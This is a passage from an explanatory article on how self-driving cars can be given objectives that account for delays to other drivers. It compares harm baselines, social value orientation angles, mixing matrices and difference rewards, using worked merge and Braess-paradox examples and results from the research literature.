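C is the other driver's cost given what the car does, and C_alt is her cost in the baseline. The paper tries three baselines: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help her, or the car carries on as before.

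We can apply these baselines to the merge and add two more, one in which car A has stopped on the main road beside the slip road and one in which a typical human is driving it. Suppose that, compared with an empty road, B loses 7 seconds if A drives on and 1 second if A yields, so yielding still saves B 6 seconds. Suppose also that B would wait 30 seconds if A had stopped, and that half of human drivers yield, so B's average delay with a human driving A is 4 seconds.

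| Baseline | B's delay in the baseline | Harm if A drives on | Harm if A yields | A yields if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is absent | 0 s | 7 | 1 | 1/6 |
| A helps as much as it can | 1 s | 6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| A typical human drives | 4 s | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A carries on as before | 7 s | 0 | 0 | never |
| A has stopped beside the slip road | 30 s | 0 | 0 | never |

The baseline affects this decision only because the formula counts harm below it as zero. Without that cut-off, we would subtract the same number from both options, and A's choice would not change.

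The stopped car is the least sensible baseline, since A would incur no penalty for anything that delays B by less than 30 seconds. It would be even worse in a formula that penalises all change, like attainable utility preservation. Compared with this baseline, driving on shortens B's delay by 23 seconds and yielding shortens it by 29, so A would be penalised more for yielding. The result also depends on where A stops, since B could merge at once if A stopped well before the slip road.

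With the typical-human baseline, the objective depends on local custom. If a share p of drivers yield, the harm from driving on is 6p seconds. With λ = 1, car A yields where half of drivers do but drives on where only one in ten does, although driving on costs B 6 seconds in both places. This may match what people regard as rude, but it makes the car least considerate where other drivers are least considerate.

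Sun and colleagues simulated a human driver who wanted to turn right while a self-driving car approached from her left. Who went first depended on the baseline. When the baseline was for the car to carry on as before, the car went first. With either of the other two baselines, it slowed down and let her turn.

The researchers also tested the idea on recordings of 153 lane changes on a California motorway. They used 100 to work out which objective best explained the drivers' choices, and the other 53 to test the result. Adding the courtesy term brought the planned paths closer to the real ones and left more room for the driver behind. This is good evidence that human drivers take some account of the trouble they cause, but weaker evidence that courteous cars would save other people time, because the researchers compared paths and gaps, not delays.

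*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) also uses a baseline in which the car is absent, but measures how far the other driver's behaviour departs from it. This avoids having to decide what counts as harm. However, any departure raises the penalty, even when the driver changes her plan because the car has made her trip easier.

The designer also has to decide whose harm counts. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, the car's objective included courtesy to a human driver but not to a third vehicle behind the car. When the weight on courtesy was high enough, the car backed up to block that vehicle until the human had passed. Similarly, a gridworld agent in "Be Considerate" whose objective gave a high weight to a neighbour's garden built a fence to protect it, which forced somebody else to take a longer route.

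### Penalties that stop the car from moving

The absent-car baseline seems the best of the five for measuring delay, because it still counts customary harms. But it also penalises the car just for being on the road. Suppose a trip is worth 600 points to the passenger and delays other people by 60 seconds in total, however carefully the car drives. The trip scores 600 − 60λ and staying in the garage scores 0, so the car won't make the trip if λ is above 10.

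Overman and Bayati prove a general version of this for penalties modelled on attainable utility preservation. Under mild conditions, a large enough weight on the penalty makes the agent choose the baseline action every time. If that action is stopping in the lane, the car fails to finish its trip and also blocks other traffic, as stopped cars did during the San Francisco blackout. *RLVP* (2026) reports the extreme case, in which agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the task did not complete it in any run, and calls this the "inaction trap".

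A car can also avoid a penalty by never finishing its task. In the main version of "Be Considerate", the term for other people applies only when the agent finishes. If the agent loses 1 point per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, it loses only 100 points in total by continuing forever. If finishing would leave other people with a weighted future value of −150, the agent does better to continue forever. A robotaxi trained this way might circle the block to avoid the penalty for parking in somebody's way, and it would not be penalised for the delays it caused by circling. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will always finish if there is no discounting, every step is penalised and finishing is possible.

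A designer can avoid these traps by limiting how much the car may give up for others, instead of choosing a weight. Rustagi and Saisubramanian give priority to each robot's assigned task and let it reduce side effects only within a *slack*, the largest loss of task performance that the designer will accept. With a slack of 5%, a car on a 20-minute trip could take up to a minute longer to avoid harming other people. It would yield at the merge, but it would never stay in the garage. If avoiding a harm would take more than a minute, the car would still cause it.

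*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reverses the order. The agent first rules out actions that cause unacceptable harm, then pursues its own goal using the actions that remain. This seems right for injuries, since saving time should never justify extra risk. For ordinary delay, a slack is more practical, because a car that was never allowed to delay anybody could hardly join a busy road.

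Overman and Bayati keep the weight but adjust it during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones. They tested this on software-engineering tasks and text-based games, and the violation rate came close to their target. Applying the method to traffic would require a record of the delay each car causes, which robotaxi companies do not publish.

### Harm that no car causes alone

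Suppose two robotaxis stop opposite each other in a narrow street. Either one alone would leave room to pass, but together they block the street and delay other drivers by 120 seconds.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without each taxi does not divide this harm correctly. Removing either taxi would clear the street, so each receives the full penalty of 120 seconds, and together the penalties are twice the harm. If another pair also blocks the street further along and the total delay is still 120 seconds, removing any one taxi leaves the other pair in the way, so all four receive a penalty of zero.

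Rustagi and Saisubramanian divide a joint penalty between the agents. Each robot first plans its own task. A central monitor then calculates the total penalty R for their combined behaviour, and works out the lowest penalty Rᵢ that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. Leaving out a tiny constant, robot i's share is

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / Σb, where bᵢ = ½(R* + R − Rᵢ)

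R* is the largest penalty possible. Each robot then replans with its own share as a penalty, within its slack.

If R* is 120, each of the two taxis gets a penalty of 60. With four taxis, no single one could have helped, so each gets 30. In both cases the penalties add up to the harm. But the formula also penalises taxis that did nothing wrong. If a third taxi is legally parked near the first pair, it gets 24 and the other two get 48 each. The formula is meant to give a smaller penalty to robots that are already doing their best, and the parked taxi does get a smaller one, but it would be fairer to give it none.

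In tests with two small wheeled robots making deliveries on a map where some harm was unavoidable, the robots were in harmful states 40% of the time without any penalty and 10% of the time with the new method. An adaptation of the "Be Considerate" reward gave 47%, which the researchers attribute to each robot being less cautious when it bears only part of the penalty. The comparison is not quite fair to "Be Considerate", which was designed for a single learning agent. The gap between 40% and 47% is also not much larger than the variation between runs.

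The method would be hard to apply to traffic. It assumes that robots don't affect one another's movements and that the side effects don't interfere with their tasks, whereas cars in a jam delay each other. In the simulations, each extra robot added less harm than the one before, but in congestion each extra car usually adds more delay. The central monitor must also track every robot, which is realistic in a warehouse with one owner but would require rival taxi companies to share data.

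### Changing the road instead of the car

Sometimes it is easier to change the surroundings than the objective. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, let a robot plan as usual while a person looks for a cheap change that removes the harm, such as covering a rug that the robot would otherwise dirty. The person chooses the change with the highest value of

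reduction in harm − cost of the change

They also simulated between 10 and 300 self-driving cars on a grid of roads with potholes. A car lost 2 points for driving fast over a shallow pothole, because the ride was bumpy, and 5 for a deep one, because it could also damage the car. The road authority could fill potholes, at a penalty of 2 points each, or lower the speed limit, at a penalty of 0.5 points per pothole. These changes substantially reduced the harm, even with many cars, and nobody had to correct each car separately. However, the harm was to the cars and their own passengers, so the simulation did not test protecting other drivers.

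The authority's formula also has a gap, because it omits the time drivers lose to a speed limit. Filling a pothole and slowing the traffic both remove the harm, so the speed limit always scores 1.5 points better per pothole, however many drivers it slows down. Only the slack limits their loss, and in this test it allowed the cost of each trip to rise by up to 25%.

At the merge, the equivalent would be a longer slip road, which would give B time to find a gap without making A brake. That would help every driver at the junction, including those whose cars' objectives don't penalise harm to others. But a city can't rebuild every junction, and a longer slip road wouldn't stop drivers from taking a shortcut that slows everyone down.

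## Giving each car a share in other drivers' rewards

The penalties in the previous section mostly discourage harm. Reward sharing trains a car on a mixture of its own reward and other drivers' rewards, so it is also rewarded for helping them. Like a group objective, this doesn't require the designer to choose a baseline. But the designer still has to decide how much weight to give other drivers' rewards, and the car needs information about what those drivers want.

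### An angle between selfish and altruistic

Psychologists use the term *social value orientation* for how much a person weighs other people's gains against her own. They often state it as an angle θ:

utility = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × other's reward

An agent at 0° counts only its own reward, and at 90° only the other agent's. At 45° it gives both rewards equal weight, and at a negative angle it gains from the other's losses.

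At the merge, yielding delays A's passenger by 1 second and saves B's passenger 6 seconds. Car A yields when 6 sin θ is greater than cos θ, so θ must be above about 9.5° (tan θ > 1/6).

| Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on B's reward | A's utility from yielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | −4.95 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 9.5° | 0.99 | 0.16 | about 0 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.54 |
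| 90° | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The threshold of 1/6 is the same as for the penalty weight λ, because tan θ and λ are both the weight on B's time relative to A's.

A car with an angle above 45° will accept a loss larger than the gain to others, so it can increase total travel time. At 60°, it would give up as much as 1.7 seconds of its passenger's time to save somebody else one second, and at 80° it would give up as much as 5.7 seconds.

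If both sides do this, they can end up no better off than if both had been selfish. In Kwon and colleagues' game, where each player picks a number between 0 and 1, two players with the same angle θ would each pick sin θ / (sin θ + cos θ). Two players at 90° therefore lose as much as two at 0°, and twice as much as two at 45°.

With more than two cars, the designer must either add up the other drivers' rewards or average them. Suppose A has four neighbours, and yielding helps one of them, B, but doesn't affect the other three. If A adds up their rewards, it still yields at angles above 9.5°. If A averages them, B's 6 seconds count as only 1.5, and A yields only above about 34°. How considerate a car is at a given angle therefore depends on which method the system uses.

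The angle also depends only on the ratio between the two weights. A reckless driver who cares equally little about her own safety and other people's would have the same 45° angle as a careful driver who cares a great deal about both. In *SocialDriveGen*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to a single scale, and add a separate coefficient for how much a driver cares about safety and comfort compared with reaching her destination.

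### Estimating the angle from human driving

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2022) credit Wilko Schwarting and colleagues with bringing the angle to self-driving cars. The method Schwarting's group published in 2019 treats an encounter as a game in which each driver maximises the mixed utility above. The software predicts how drivers with different angles would move, then estimates the angle of the driver in front of it by comparing those predictions with what she is doing. The group reported that including the angle reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25% on recordings of human driving.

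Estimating how generous other drivers are helps a car predict whether one of them will let it in. But better prediction doesn't make the car considerate, since a purely selfish car could use the same estimates to find generous drivers and cut in front of them.

It is also hard to tell generosity from caution. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, point out that a selfish driver may drive conservatively to protect herself. She might leave a gap for a merging car because she fears it will hit her, and the software could easily classify this as altruism. The error may do little harm if the estimates are used only to predict her path, but it would matter more if a designer used them as evidence of how much time people are willing to give up for strangers.

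### Altruistic cars at a motorway merge

In an earlier version of their paper, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when self-driving cars themselves have different angles. They simulated a motorway with four self-driving cars and 20 human drivers, where one vehicle had to merge from a slip road. No vehicle could stop, so one that failed to merge hit a barrier at the end of the slip road.

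The simulated human drivers followed standard formulas for keeping their distance and changing lanes. The researchers took the distribution of politeness among these drivers from a trust game, an economics experiment unrelated to driving.

Each self-driving car could accelerate, brake, carry on, or change lanes left or right. Its own reward depended on measures such as speed, distance and smoothness. An altruistic car also received a share of other vehicles' rewards, with nearby vehicles counting for more, and a bonus if the merge succeeded. The researchers trained some cars to be selfish, using only their own rewards, some with a share of only other self-driving cars' rewards, and some with a share of human drivers' rewards as well. They ran 2,000 new test episodes and measured failed merges, crashes and the average distance travelled.

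When a human-driven vehicle was merging, it failed in most episodes if the self-driving cars were selfish or cared only about one another. A self-driving car took more risks to get in, but it still failed in more than a third of episodes when the other cars were selfish. The results were much better when all the self-driving cars cared about everyone:

| Self-driving cars that care about everyone | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance |
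|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

In one recorded example, a self-driving car slowed down and moved left to open a gap, while the self-driving cars ahead of it sped up. After the merge, a human driver was in its way, so it moved back to the right and followed the other self-driving cars.

A car that slows down for one vehicle may hold up everyone behind it, as at the merge with ten cars close behind. Toghi and colleagues checked this and found that both human-driven and self-driving vehicles travelled further on average when the self-driving cars shared in other drivers' rewards than when they were selfish. This is encouraging, but some of the difference probably comes from fewer crashes, because a vehicle that hits a barrier doesn't travel further. We can't tell from the average how much time the drivers behind lost.

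The researchers also designed the scene so that no car could make room for the merging vehicle by itself, which partly explains why a single altruistic car did so badly. On a quieter road, one altruistic car might be enough.

The bonus raises a more serious doubt, because Toghi and colleagues say it had about ten times as much influence on training as the other terms. The cars therefore learned mainly to help one vehicle do one thing. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce coordinated help, but weaker evidence that a general concern for other drivers would have produced it.

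### When altruism is set too high

Toghi and colleagues trained many sets of cars with angles from 0° to 90° and looked for the angle with the lowest value of

½ × percentage of episodes with a crash + ½ × percentage of failed merges

The best angle was between the two extremes, and purely altruistic cars did worse than moderately altruistic ones. One likely reason is that a car at 90° isn't rewarded for its own speed or smoothness, so it is rewarded for making progress only when this helps someone else.

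The best angle in this test may not be best for traffic. Most of the crashes in the simulator were failed merges, so the two percentages largely measure the same thing, and neither measures delay. A car tuned to this angle could open a gap every time and still hold up the vehicles behind it longer than necessary.

The same group had already run a simpler test in *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021). They compared cars at only two angles, 0° and 45°, and assumed the worst case, in which every human driver was selfish. The cars at 45° had fewer crashes and improved the flow of traffic. Altruism can therefore still help when human drivers are selfish, at least when they are not trying to exploit it.

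### Exits and aggressive drivers

Valiente and colleagues extended the experiments to motorway exits and to different kinds of human driver. Their aggressive drivers stayed half a second behind the vehicle in front and braked hard, while their conservative drivers stayed three seconds behind. The table gives the percentage of episodes with a crash.

| Human drivers | One altruistic car | All self-driving cars altruistic |
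|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 24.1% | 0.2% |
| Moderate | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| Conservative | 2.3% | 0% |

Altruism made the most difference among aggressive drivers. The self-driving cars had to slow the traffic down to make room for a merging car, because the other drivers would not. Conservative drivers already left enough room, so the cars learned to speed up instead. A fixed rule such as "always brake for a merging car" would not have produced this sensible behaviour.

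The very low crash rates are due partly to altruism and partly to a safety check that blocked any action likely to cause an immediate collision. A similar earlier design from the same group crashed in 3.1% of episodes among aggressive drivers, compared with 0.2% for the new one.

Valiente and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drivers are not based on recordings of real people. Real drivers may also react differently once they know a car will make room for them.

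### Learning how much to care

Instead of choosing one angle in advance, a designer can let the training process adjust it. Zhenghao Peng and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021, called Coordinated Policy Optimization. Each simulated car trains on

cos θ × own reward + sin θ × average reward of nearby cars

A separate learning step adjusts the angles to raise the combined reward of all the cars. Each car thus learns from its own and its neighbours' rewards, which are fairly easy to trace to its actions. The reward of the whole group determines how much weight the car gives to its neighbours' rewards. Peng and colleagues reported that this method outperformed several standard training methods in simulated junctions, roundabouts and other crowded scenes.

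The method learns how much weight a car's reward should give to its neighbours' rewards, but the designer still decides how near another car must be to count as a neighbour. If a car brakes and the delay spreads to a queue half a kilometre back, the drivers at the end of that queue are too far away to count, so their delay doesn't affect the car's reward.

### The mixing matrix in D3C

In D3C, the method that Gemp and colleagues tested on the four-driver network, the agents adjust the weights themselves. Each agent tries to minimise a loss, such as its travel time. A table of weights called the mixing matrix, A, sets out who takes on whose loss. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's loss that agent j takes on, so agent j minimises

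Lⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ × (loss of agent i)

Agent i controls the weights in row i. None of them can be negative, and they must add up to 1.

Suppose that at the merge A keeps all of its own loss, while B keeps 80% of its loss and passes 20% to A. Car A now has a modified loss of 1 if it yields and 1.2 (a fifth of B's 6 seconds) if it drives on, so it yields. It would yield whenever B passed it more than a sixth of B's loss. Sharing the loss changes the quantity that A tries to minimise, but not the number of seconds the passengers lose for each action.

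Because every row adds up to 1, the modified losses always add up to the original total. If A drives on, they are 1.2 and 4.8, which still add up to 6. Social value orientation does not preserve the total. With both cars at 45°, their utilities from yielding add up to about 7.1, although the pair saves only 5 seconds. This does no harm in training, but the sum of the cars' scores no longer shows how much time the group saved.

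The agents start with 99% of the weight on their own losses and then look for weights that lower the price of anarchy. They can't calculate it directly in a large system, because they would need to know both the worst equilibrium and the best possible outcome. Gemp and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit that applies to one small learning step. For positive losses that change smoothly, it is the highest value among the agents of

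1 + Δt × max(0, d(log Lᵢ)/dt + |∇Lᵢ|² / (μLᵢ))

Here Δt is the size of the step, d(log Lᵢ)/dt is the proportional rate at which agent i's modified loss is rising, and ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the agent's own choices. The designer chooses the constant μ.

If nobody else changed anything, an agent following the slope downwards would reduce its loss at a rate of |∇Lᵢ|². When μ is 1, the formula adds this amount back, which leaves only the effect of the other agents' changes. The limit therefore measures an externality. It rises when the agents' learning harms one another and otherwise equals 1.

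In practice, the agents use a simpler rule. They keep their mixing weights while their losses are falling and change them when their losses rise. Gemp and colleagues compare this to "win-stay, lose-shift", a successful strategy in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that can't calculate the slopes can try a small random change to its weights for a while, then move them the other way if its loss goes up. It needs to know the other agents' rewards, but not how they make their decisions.

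On the four-driver network, D3C brought the average total travel time close to the lowest possible, with trips of about 65 minutes instead of the 80 that ordinary learners reached. D3C agents also had shorter average commutes than ordinary learners across 1,000 random networks with Braess's paradox. When the researchers removed the shortcut, both methods came close to the best result.

These results are strong, but the networks are very small. Each agent has to receive rewards from all the others, which is practical for four drivers but not for a city. Gemp and colleagues suggest that agents could share with only a sample of the population, and leave this to future work. The limit also covers only one small step at a time, so agents that lower it at every step could still end up in a poor equilibrium.

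Cooperation was not always stable either. In a game where two agents collect coins, an agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was its colour. The agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, then went back to taking them for a time before they cooperated again. Manufacturers would probably have to finish this kind of learning in simulation, because it would be hard to justify letting a car drive selfishly on real roads, even for a week.

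### When another driver's goal is unknown

All these methods need a measure of how well other drivers are doing. A self-driving car could send its reward to other self-driving cars, but a human driver can't. She may be late for work or looking for a parking space, and a self-driving car has no direct way of knowing which.

Tian and colleagues argue that one driver generally can't observe another's goal, so it is unrealistic to assume that she cares about it. In their system, a car's concern for others covers only qualities it can infer, such as safety and comfort:

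λ × (cos θ × own safety and comfort + sin θ × others' safety and comfort) + own task reward

The coefficient λ sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with the car's task, such as changing lanes. The safety and comfort terms also include keeping to the lane and maintaining speed.

This is easier to calculate, but it leaves out some of the delays that matter most. Suppose a self-driving car travels beside a driver who wants to leave at the next exit, and doesn't let her change lanes. She can carry on safely and comfortably at the same speed, so the formula would record almost no harm, although she might lose ten minutes before she could turn round.

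The system creates traffic for testing other driving software and is not meant to drive real cars. Tian and colleagues tested it with selfish cars around the car whose angle they changed:

| Angle of the car | Scenes within 4 seconds of a collision | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | 72.7% | 0.31 |
| 0° | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| 45° | 63.6% | 0.48 |

A more considerate car had fewer close encounters and also did better at its own task. But all the percentages are multiples of 1/55, which suggests the test used only 55 scenes. The fall from 67.3% to 63.6% would then amount to two scenes. Reducing λ to 0.3 had a much larger effect than changing the angle, raising the task reward to 0.69.

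One reply to the objection is that the car needs information about other drivers' goals only during training. A simulator contains every vehicle's destination and can calculate how much each action helps or delays each vehicle. On the road, the trained car would act on what its sensors detect, such as a driver's speed, position and indicators. This is sometimes enough, as when a vehicle on a slip road has to merge whatever its final destination.

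This is much harder at an exit, because most of the vehicles passing it don't want to leave. Valiente and colleagues avoided the problem by marking the vehicle that had to merge or exit in the images the self-driving cars received. Such information seems to matter. In the merging experiment, failed merges fell from 4.2% to 1.7% when Toghi and colleagues added the merging vehicle to what the cars could observe. The cars in these experiments had help they wouldn't have on a real motorway, and we don't know how well they would do without it.

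### Two cars that wait for each other

Very considerate cars can also delay each other. In a made-up example, two cars arrive at a junction together. If one goes, the other loses 3 seconds. If both wait, each loses 5 seconds and they face the same choice again.

Below 45°, each car prefers to go first. Above 45°, each prefers the other to go first, so both may wait. Neither wants this outcome, because it delays both cars. If car A knew that B was going to wait, it would go, even at 90°. The cars get stuck because each expects the other to move.

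An angle of exactly 45° removes the disagreement, since both cars then have the same objective, to minimize the total delay. But the total is 3 seconds whichever car goes first, so this objective doesn't determine which one should, and the cars need a shared convention, like the Tartu cars.

Concern for others therefore works better as an addition to right-of-way rules than as a replacement for them. The rules set who goes first by default, and a car with priority can still yield when somebody else would gain much more. Without that default, a car may yield too readily, and Waymo's early cars showed how annoying that can be. We don't know whether they yielded out of altruism or caution, but either way they delayed the drivers behind them.

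### Weights that fail in a different setting

A weight that works at one junction can be too small elsewhere. At the merge, an angle of 9.5° is enough. On the four-driver network, the first driver to take the shortcut saves 15 minutes and delays the others by 20 minutes in total. She stays off it only if θ is above about 37°, where tan θ = 15/20. Cars with an angle of 20° would let each other merge, but two of the four would still take the shortcut, and the total travel time would be 270 minutes instead of 260.

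What a car learns can also depend on the drivers it trained with. Valiente and colleagues trained altruistic cars in one kind of traffic and tested them in another. Cars trained among conservative drivers did worst among aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to rely on humans to make room. Cars trained among moderate drivers, or a mixture of all three kinds, adapted much better. Cars trained on merges could also handle exits, and those trained on exits could handle merges.

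This answers part of the objection. The researchers reused the best angle from their earlier work instead of searching for a new one in each setting, so their test shows that altruistic driving can transfer to new traffic, but not that the same angle is best everywhere. Coordinated Policy Optimization and D3C can adjust their weights to a new setting, but only by training in it.

If the goal is to minimise total travel time, the designer can set the angle to 45° without searching for it, and add up the other drivers' times instead of averaging them, so that a second counts the same whoever loses it. The car then yields at the merge, stays off the shortcut, and drives on when ten cars are close behind. This works only if the car can estimate the delay to everyone it affects, including drivers far behind it. Every car also has the same objective, the group's total travel time, so a car can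 find it very hard to tell how much of that total is due to its own driving.

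## Shared group rewards, difference rewards and tolls

If a city wants the lowest total travel time, it could require every car to use the negative of that total as its own score, so that less time scores higher. This is a *team reward*. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, call a reward *factored* if any change by one agent raises its own score exactly when it raises the group's. A team reward is factored by definition, but it can still be hard to learn from.

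### Why cars learn little from a team reward

Suppose a city has 10,000 cars, and each car's trip time typically varies by about 5 minutes from day to day, independently of the others. These variations partly cancel, but the total travel time still varies by about 500 minutes (5 × √10,000). If one car could reduce that total by 50 minutes by changing its route, it would have to try each route about 800 times to detect the difference reliably. At one commute a day, this would take more than four years. These numbers are invented, and the difference would probably be harder to detect in real traffic, because rain delays many cars at once.

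*Credit assignment* is the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways learning fails without it. An agent can receive a "spurious" reward for something a teammate did out of its sight, and learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time. An agent can also become lazy. In the paper's example, two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores. When the weaker player shoots, the team usually does worse, so she learns to stop shooting and never improves. Similarly, a car whose first attempts at merging hold up traffic might learn to stay on the slip road.

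Their remedy was *value decomposition*. During training, a neural network learns to write the team's expected future reward as a sum with one part for each agent:

Q ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and aᵢ is its action. After training, each agent picks the action that maximizes its own part of the sum. Together, these choices also maximize the whole sum. In a set of two-player maze tasks, this worked much better than using one controller for both players or letting each learn separately from the team reward.

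However, a sum of separate parts can't describe route choice exactly, because the value of a driver's route depends on what the other drivers do. On the four-driver network, going through A is a good choice if two of the other three drivers go through B, but a bad one if all three also go through A.

### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is to subtract what the group would have scored without the agent:

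Dᵢ = G(everyone) − G(everyone except agent i)

G is the group's score. They named this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be had he never lived. Most later researchers call it a *difference reward*.

D is factored because its second term leaves out agent i, so the agent's actions cannot change that term. When the agent changes its action, D changes by exactly as much as G.

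A difference reward gives a car the same incentives as a team reward, but with much less noise. If the car in the example affects only about 20 others, the subtraction removes the variation in nearly 10,000 other trips. The car would then need only a few days on each route to learn which is better.

For travel times, the difference is the driver's own time plus the delay she causes others, and she tries to minimize this sum. The table shows these sums in minutes for the four-driver network.

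| What the other three do | Her choice | Her own time | Delay to others | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take the shortcut | Shortcut | 80 | 60 | 140 |
| All take the shortcut | Outer route | 85 | 30 | **115** |
| Keep to an even split | Her outer route | 65 | 10 | **75** |
| Keep to an even split | Shortcut | 50 | 30 | 80 |

In the first row, the other three drivers take 80 minutes each with her and would take 60 without her, so she delays them by 60 minutes in total. If she counted only her own time, she would stay on the shortcut when everyone is on it, and would switch to it when the drivers are evenly split between the routes. With the difference reward, she leaves the shortcut in the first case and stays off it in the second.

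Leaving the crowded shortcut cuts her sum by 25 minutes and the group's total by the same amount, from 320 to 295. The others then have a reason to leave too, and the total drops to 270, 265 and finally 260. The even split is the only stable arrangement, so the price of anarchy falls from 1.23 to 1.

The four sums at the even split add up to 300 minutes, although the drivers spend only 260 on the road. The charges for the two robotaxis that block a narrow street also added up to more than the harm. The excess would matter if the charges were meant to divide the blame, but the incentive is still right, because the charge for one taxi falls to zero once the other moves.

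The method fails with two such pairs in the same street, where every difference is zero. A team reward fails there too, because no taxi can improve the total by moving alone.

### Wolpert and Tumer's tests on Braess's paradox

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on data networks, where routers pass packets of data towards their destinations. Internet routers commonly send each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet, much as a driver takes the fastest route. Wolpert and Tumer compared routers that work this way with routers that learned from difference rewards, on networks of 5 to 18 routers, before and after adding links. The table gives the average cost per packet on one network with the same basic layout as the four-driver example.

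| Traffic load | Cheapest path, before | Cheapest path, after | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.0 | 52.0 | 61.1 | 51.7 |
| 3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 72.0 | 87.4 | 72.3 | 73.4 |

In light traffic, the new link helped both methods. In heavier traffic, it sharply raised costs for routers that chose the lowest-cost path but had little effect on those using difference rewards. Across all the networks, choosing the lowest-cost path led to costs up to 32% higher than using difference rewards.

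In these tests, however, a second program that knew the load on every router made about half of the decisions in place of the learners. Without it, the learners did about as well as shortest-path routing on this network and worse on the largest one. The experiments are good evidence that the objective is right, but they also show that a simple learner can fail to make use of it.

### Difference rewards for self-driving cars

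Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues applied a similar reward to cars in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025). They began with a small network where the best route for each driver was also best for the group. Ten selfish self-driving cars still failed to settle on that route in the time allowed. The cars averaged 62 to 66 seconds, and the 12 human drivers averaged 62 to 70. When the cars' reward also included the delay they caused, their average fell to 57–60 seconds and the human drivers' to 51–52. The extra term helped here by making the best route easier to learn.

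The same paper reports a much weaker result on the road network of Saint-Arnoult, a French town. With ten self-driving cars among 111 vehicles, total travel time fell by 5 seconds out of more than seven and a half hours. This is less than the variation between runs, so it is very weak evidence of an improvement.

A larger test followed a year later. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. Each driver chose among four routes. After 300 simulated days, 40% of the drivers switched to self-driving cars, which then trained for 10,000 days with the reward

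−(own travel time) − β × (delay to everyone else)

Setting β = 0 makes the cars selfish, and setting β = 1 gives the difference reward. The table shows how much time each group saved in a final 100-day test, compared with before the self-driving cars arrived.

| Cars' reward | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | −1.7% | +3.7% | +0.5% |
| With delay to others (β = 0.1) | −1.1% | +3.8% | +0.9% |

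Selfish cars saved time partly by delaying human drivers, and the extra term reduced that delay by about a third. The paper's claim that the self-driving cars also gained is weak, because they gained only 0.05 percentage points and the results varied by about 0.7 points between runs.

Surprisingly, a larger weight reduced the overall saving. At β = 0.2 it fell to about 0.4%, slightly less than with selfish cars, and at β = 0.5 it was lower still. In theory, β = 1 should give the best incentives for reducing the total, so the problem probably lies in the learning rather than the objective. In a detailed simulation, removing one car can change who catches a green light several streets away, so the delay term may be very noisy, and a larger weight would amplify that noise.

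### Simulating the world without the car

Nobody can observe how traffic would have gone without a particular car, so someone has to estimate it. Psarou and colleagues reran each day's traffic in Ingolstadt once for every self-driving car, with that car removed. With about 414 cars and 10,000 days, this required 4.14 million extra simulations.

They then tried applying the delay term only to the 40% of cars whose route choices seemed to affect the total most. This cut the extra simulations to about 2.5 million, including those needed to find the influential cars, and kept about two thirds of the improvement for human drivers. When only the most influential 10% had the delay term, those cars ended up 0.2% slower than before, while the self-driving cars that stayed selfish were 4.2% faster. Where and when the influential cars travelled may explain some of that gap.

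The reruns also keep every other driver on the same route. In reality, some drivers would switch to the road the missing car left less crowded, so the true difference could be smaller or larger than the simulated one.

A designer can replace the car's action with a default one instead of removing the car. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that choosing this default can be problematic. But as with a harm penalty that has no cut-off, the choice can't change which action scores best, so a poor default mainly slows learning.

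Another way to save simulations is to learn a model that predicts the group's score. COMA, the method in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), uses such a model to compare the predicted score for an agent's action with the average predicted score for the actions it might have taken, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a difference reward computed from a learned model. COMA was very influential, but *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) says that few people use it now because newer methods tend to do better.

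The same problem arises in teams of language-model agents, where one agent can do little and still share the team's reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that comparing the result with and without an agent would solve this, but that doing so directly takes too much computation when agents write long texts, so it uses approximations that need less. C3, a method discussed in *The Trace Is the State* (2026), uses a single reward at the end of the task to estimate how the result would have changed if an agent had not sent a particular message, or had sent a different one. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the computation C3 needs grows with the length of the conversation and the number of messages.

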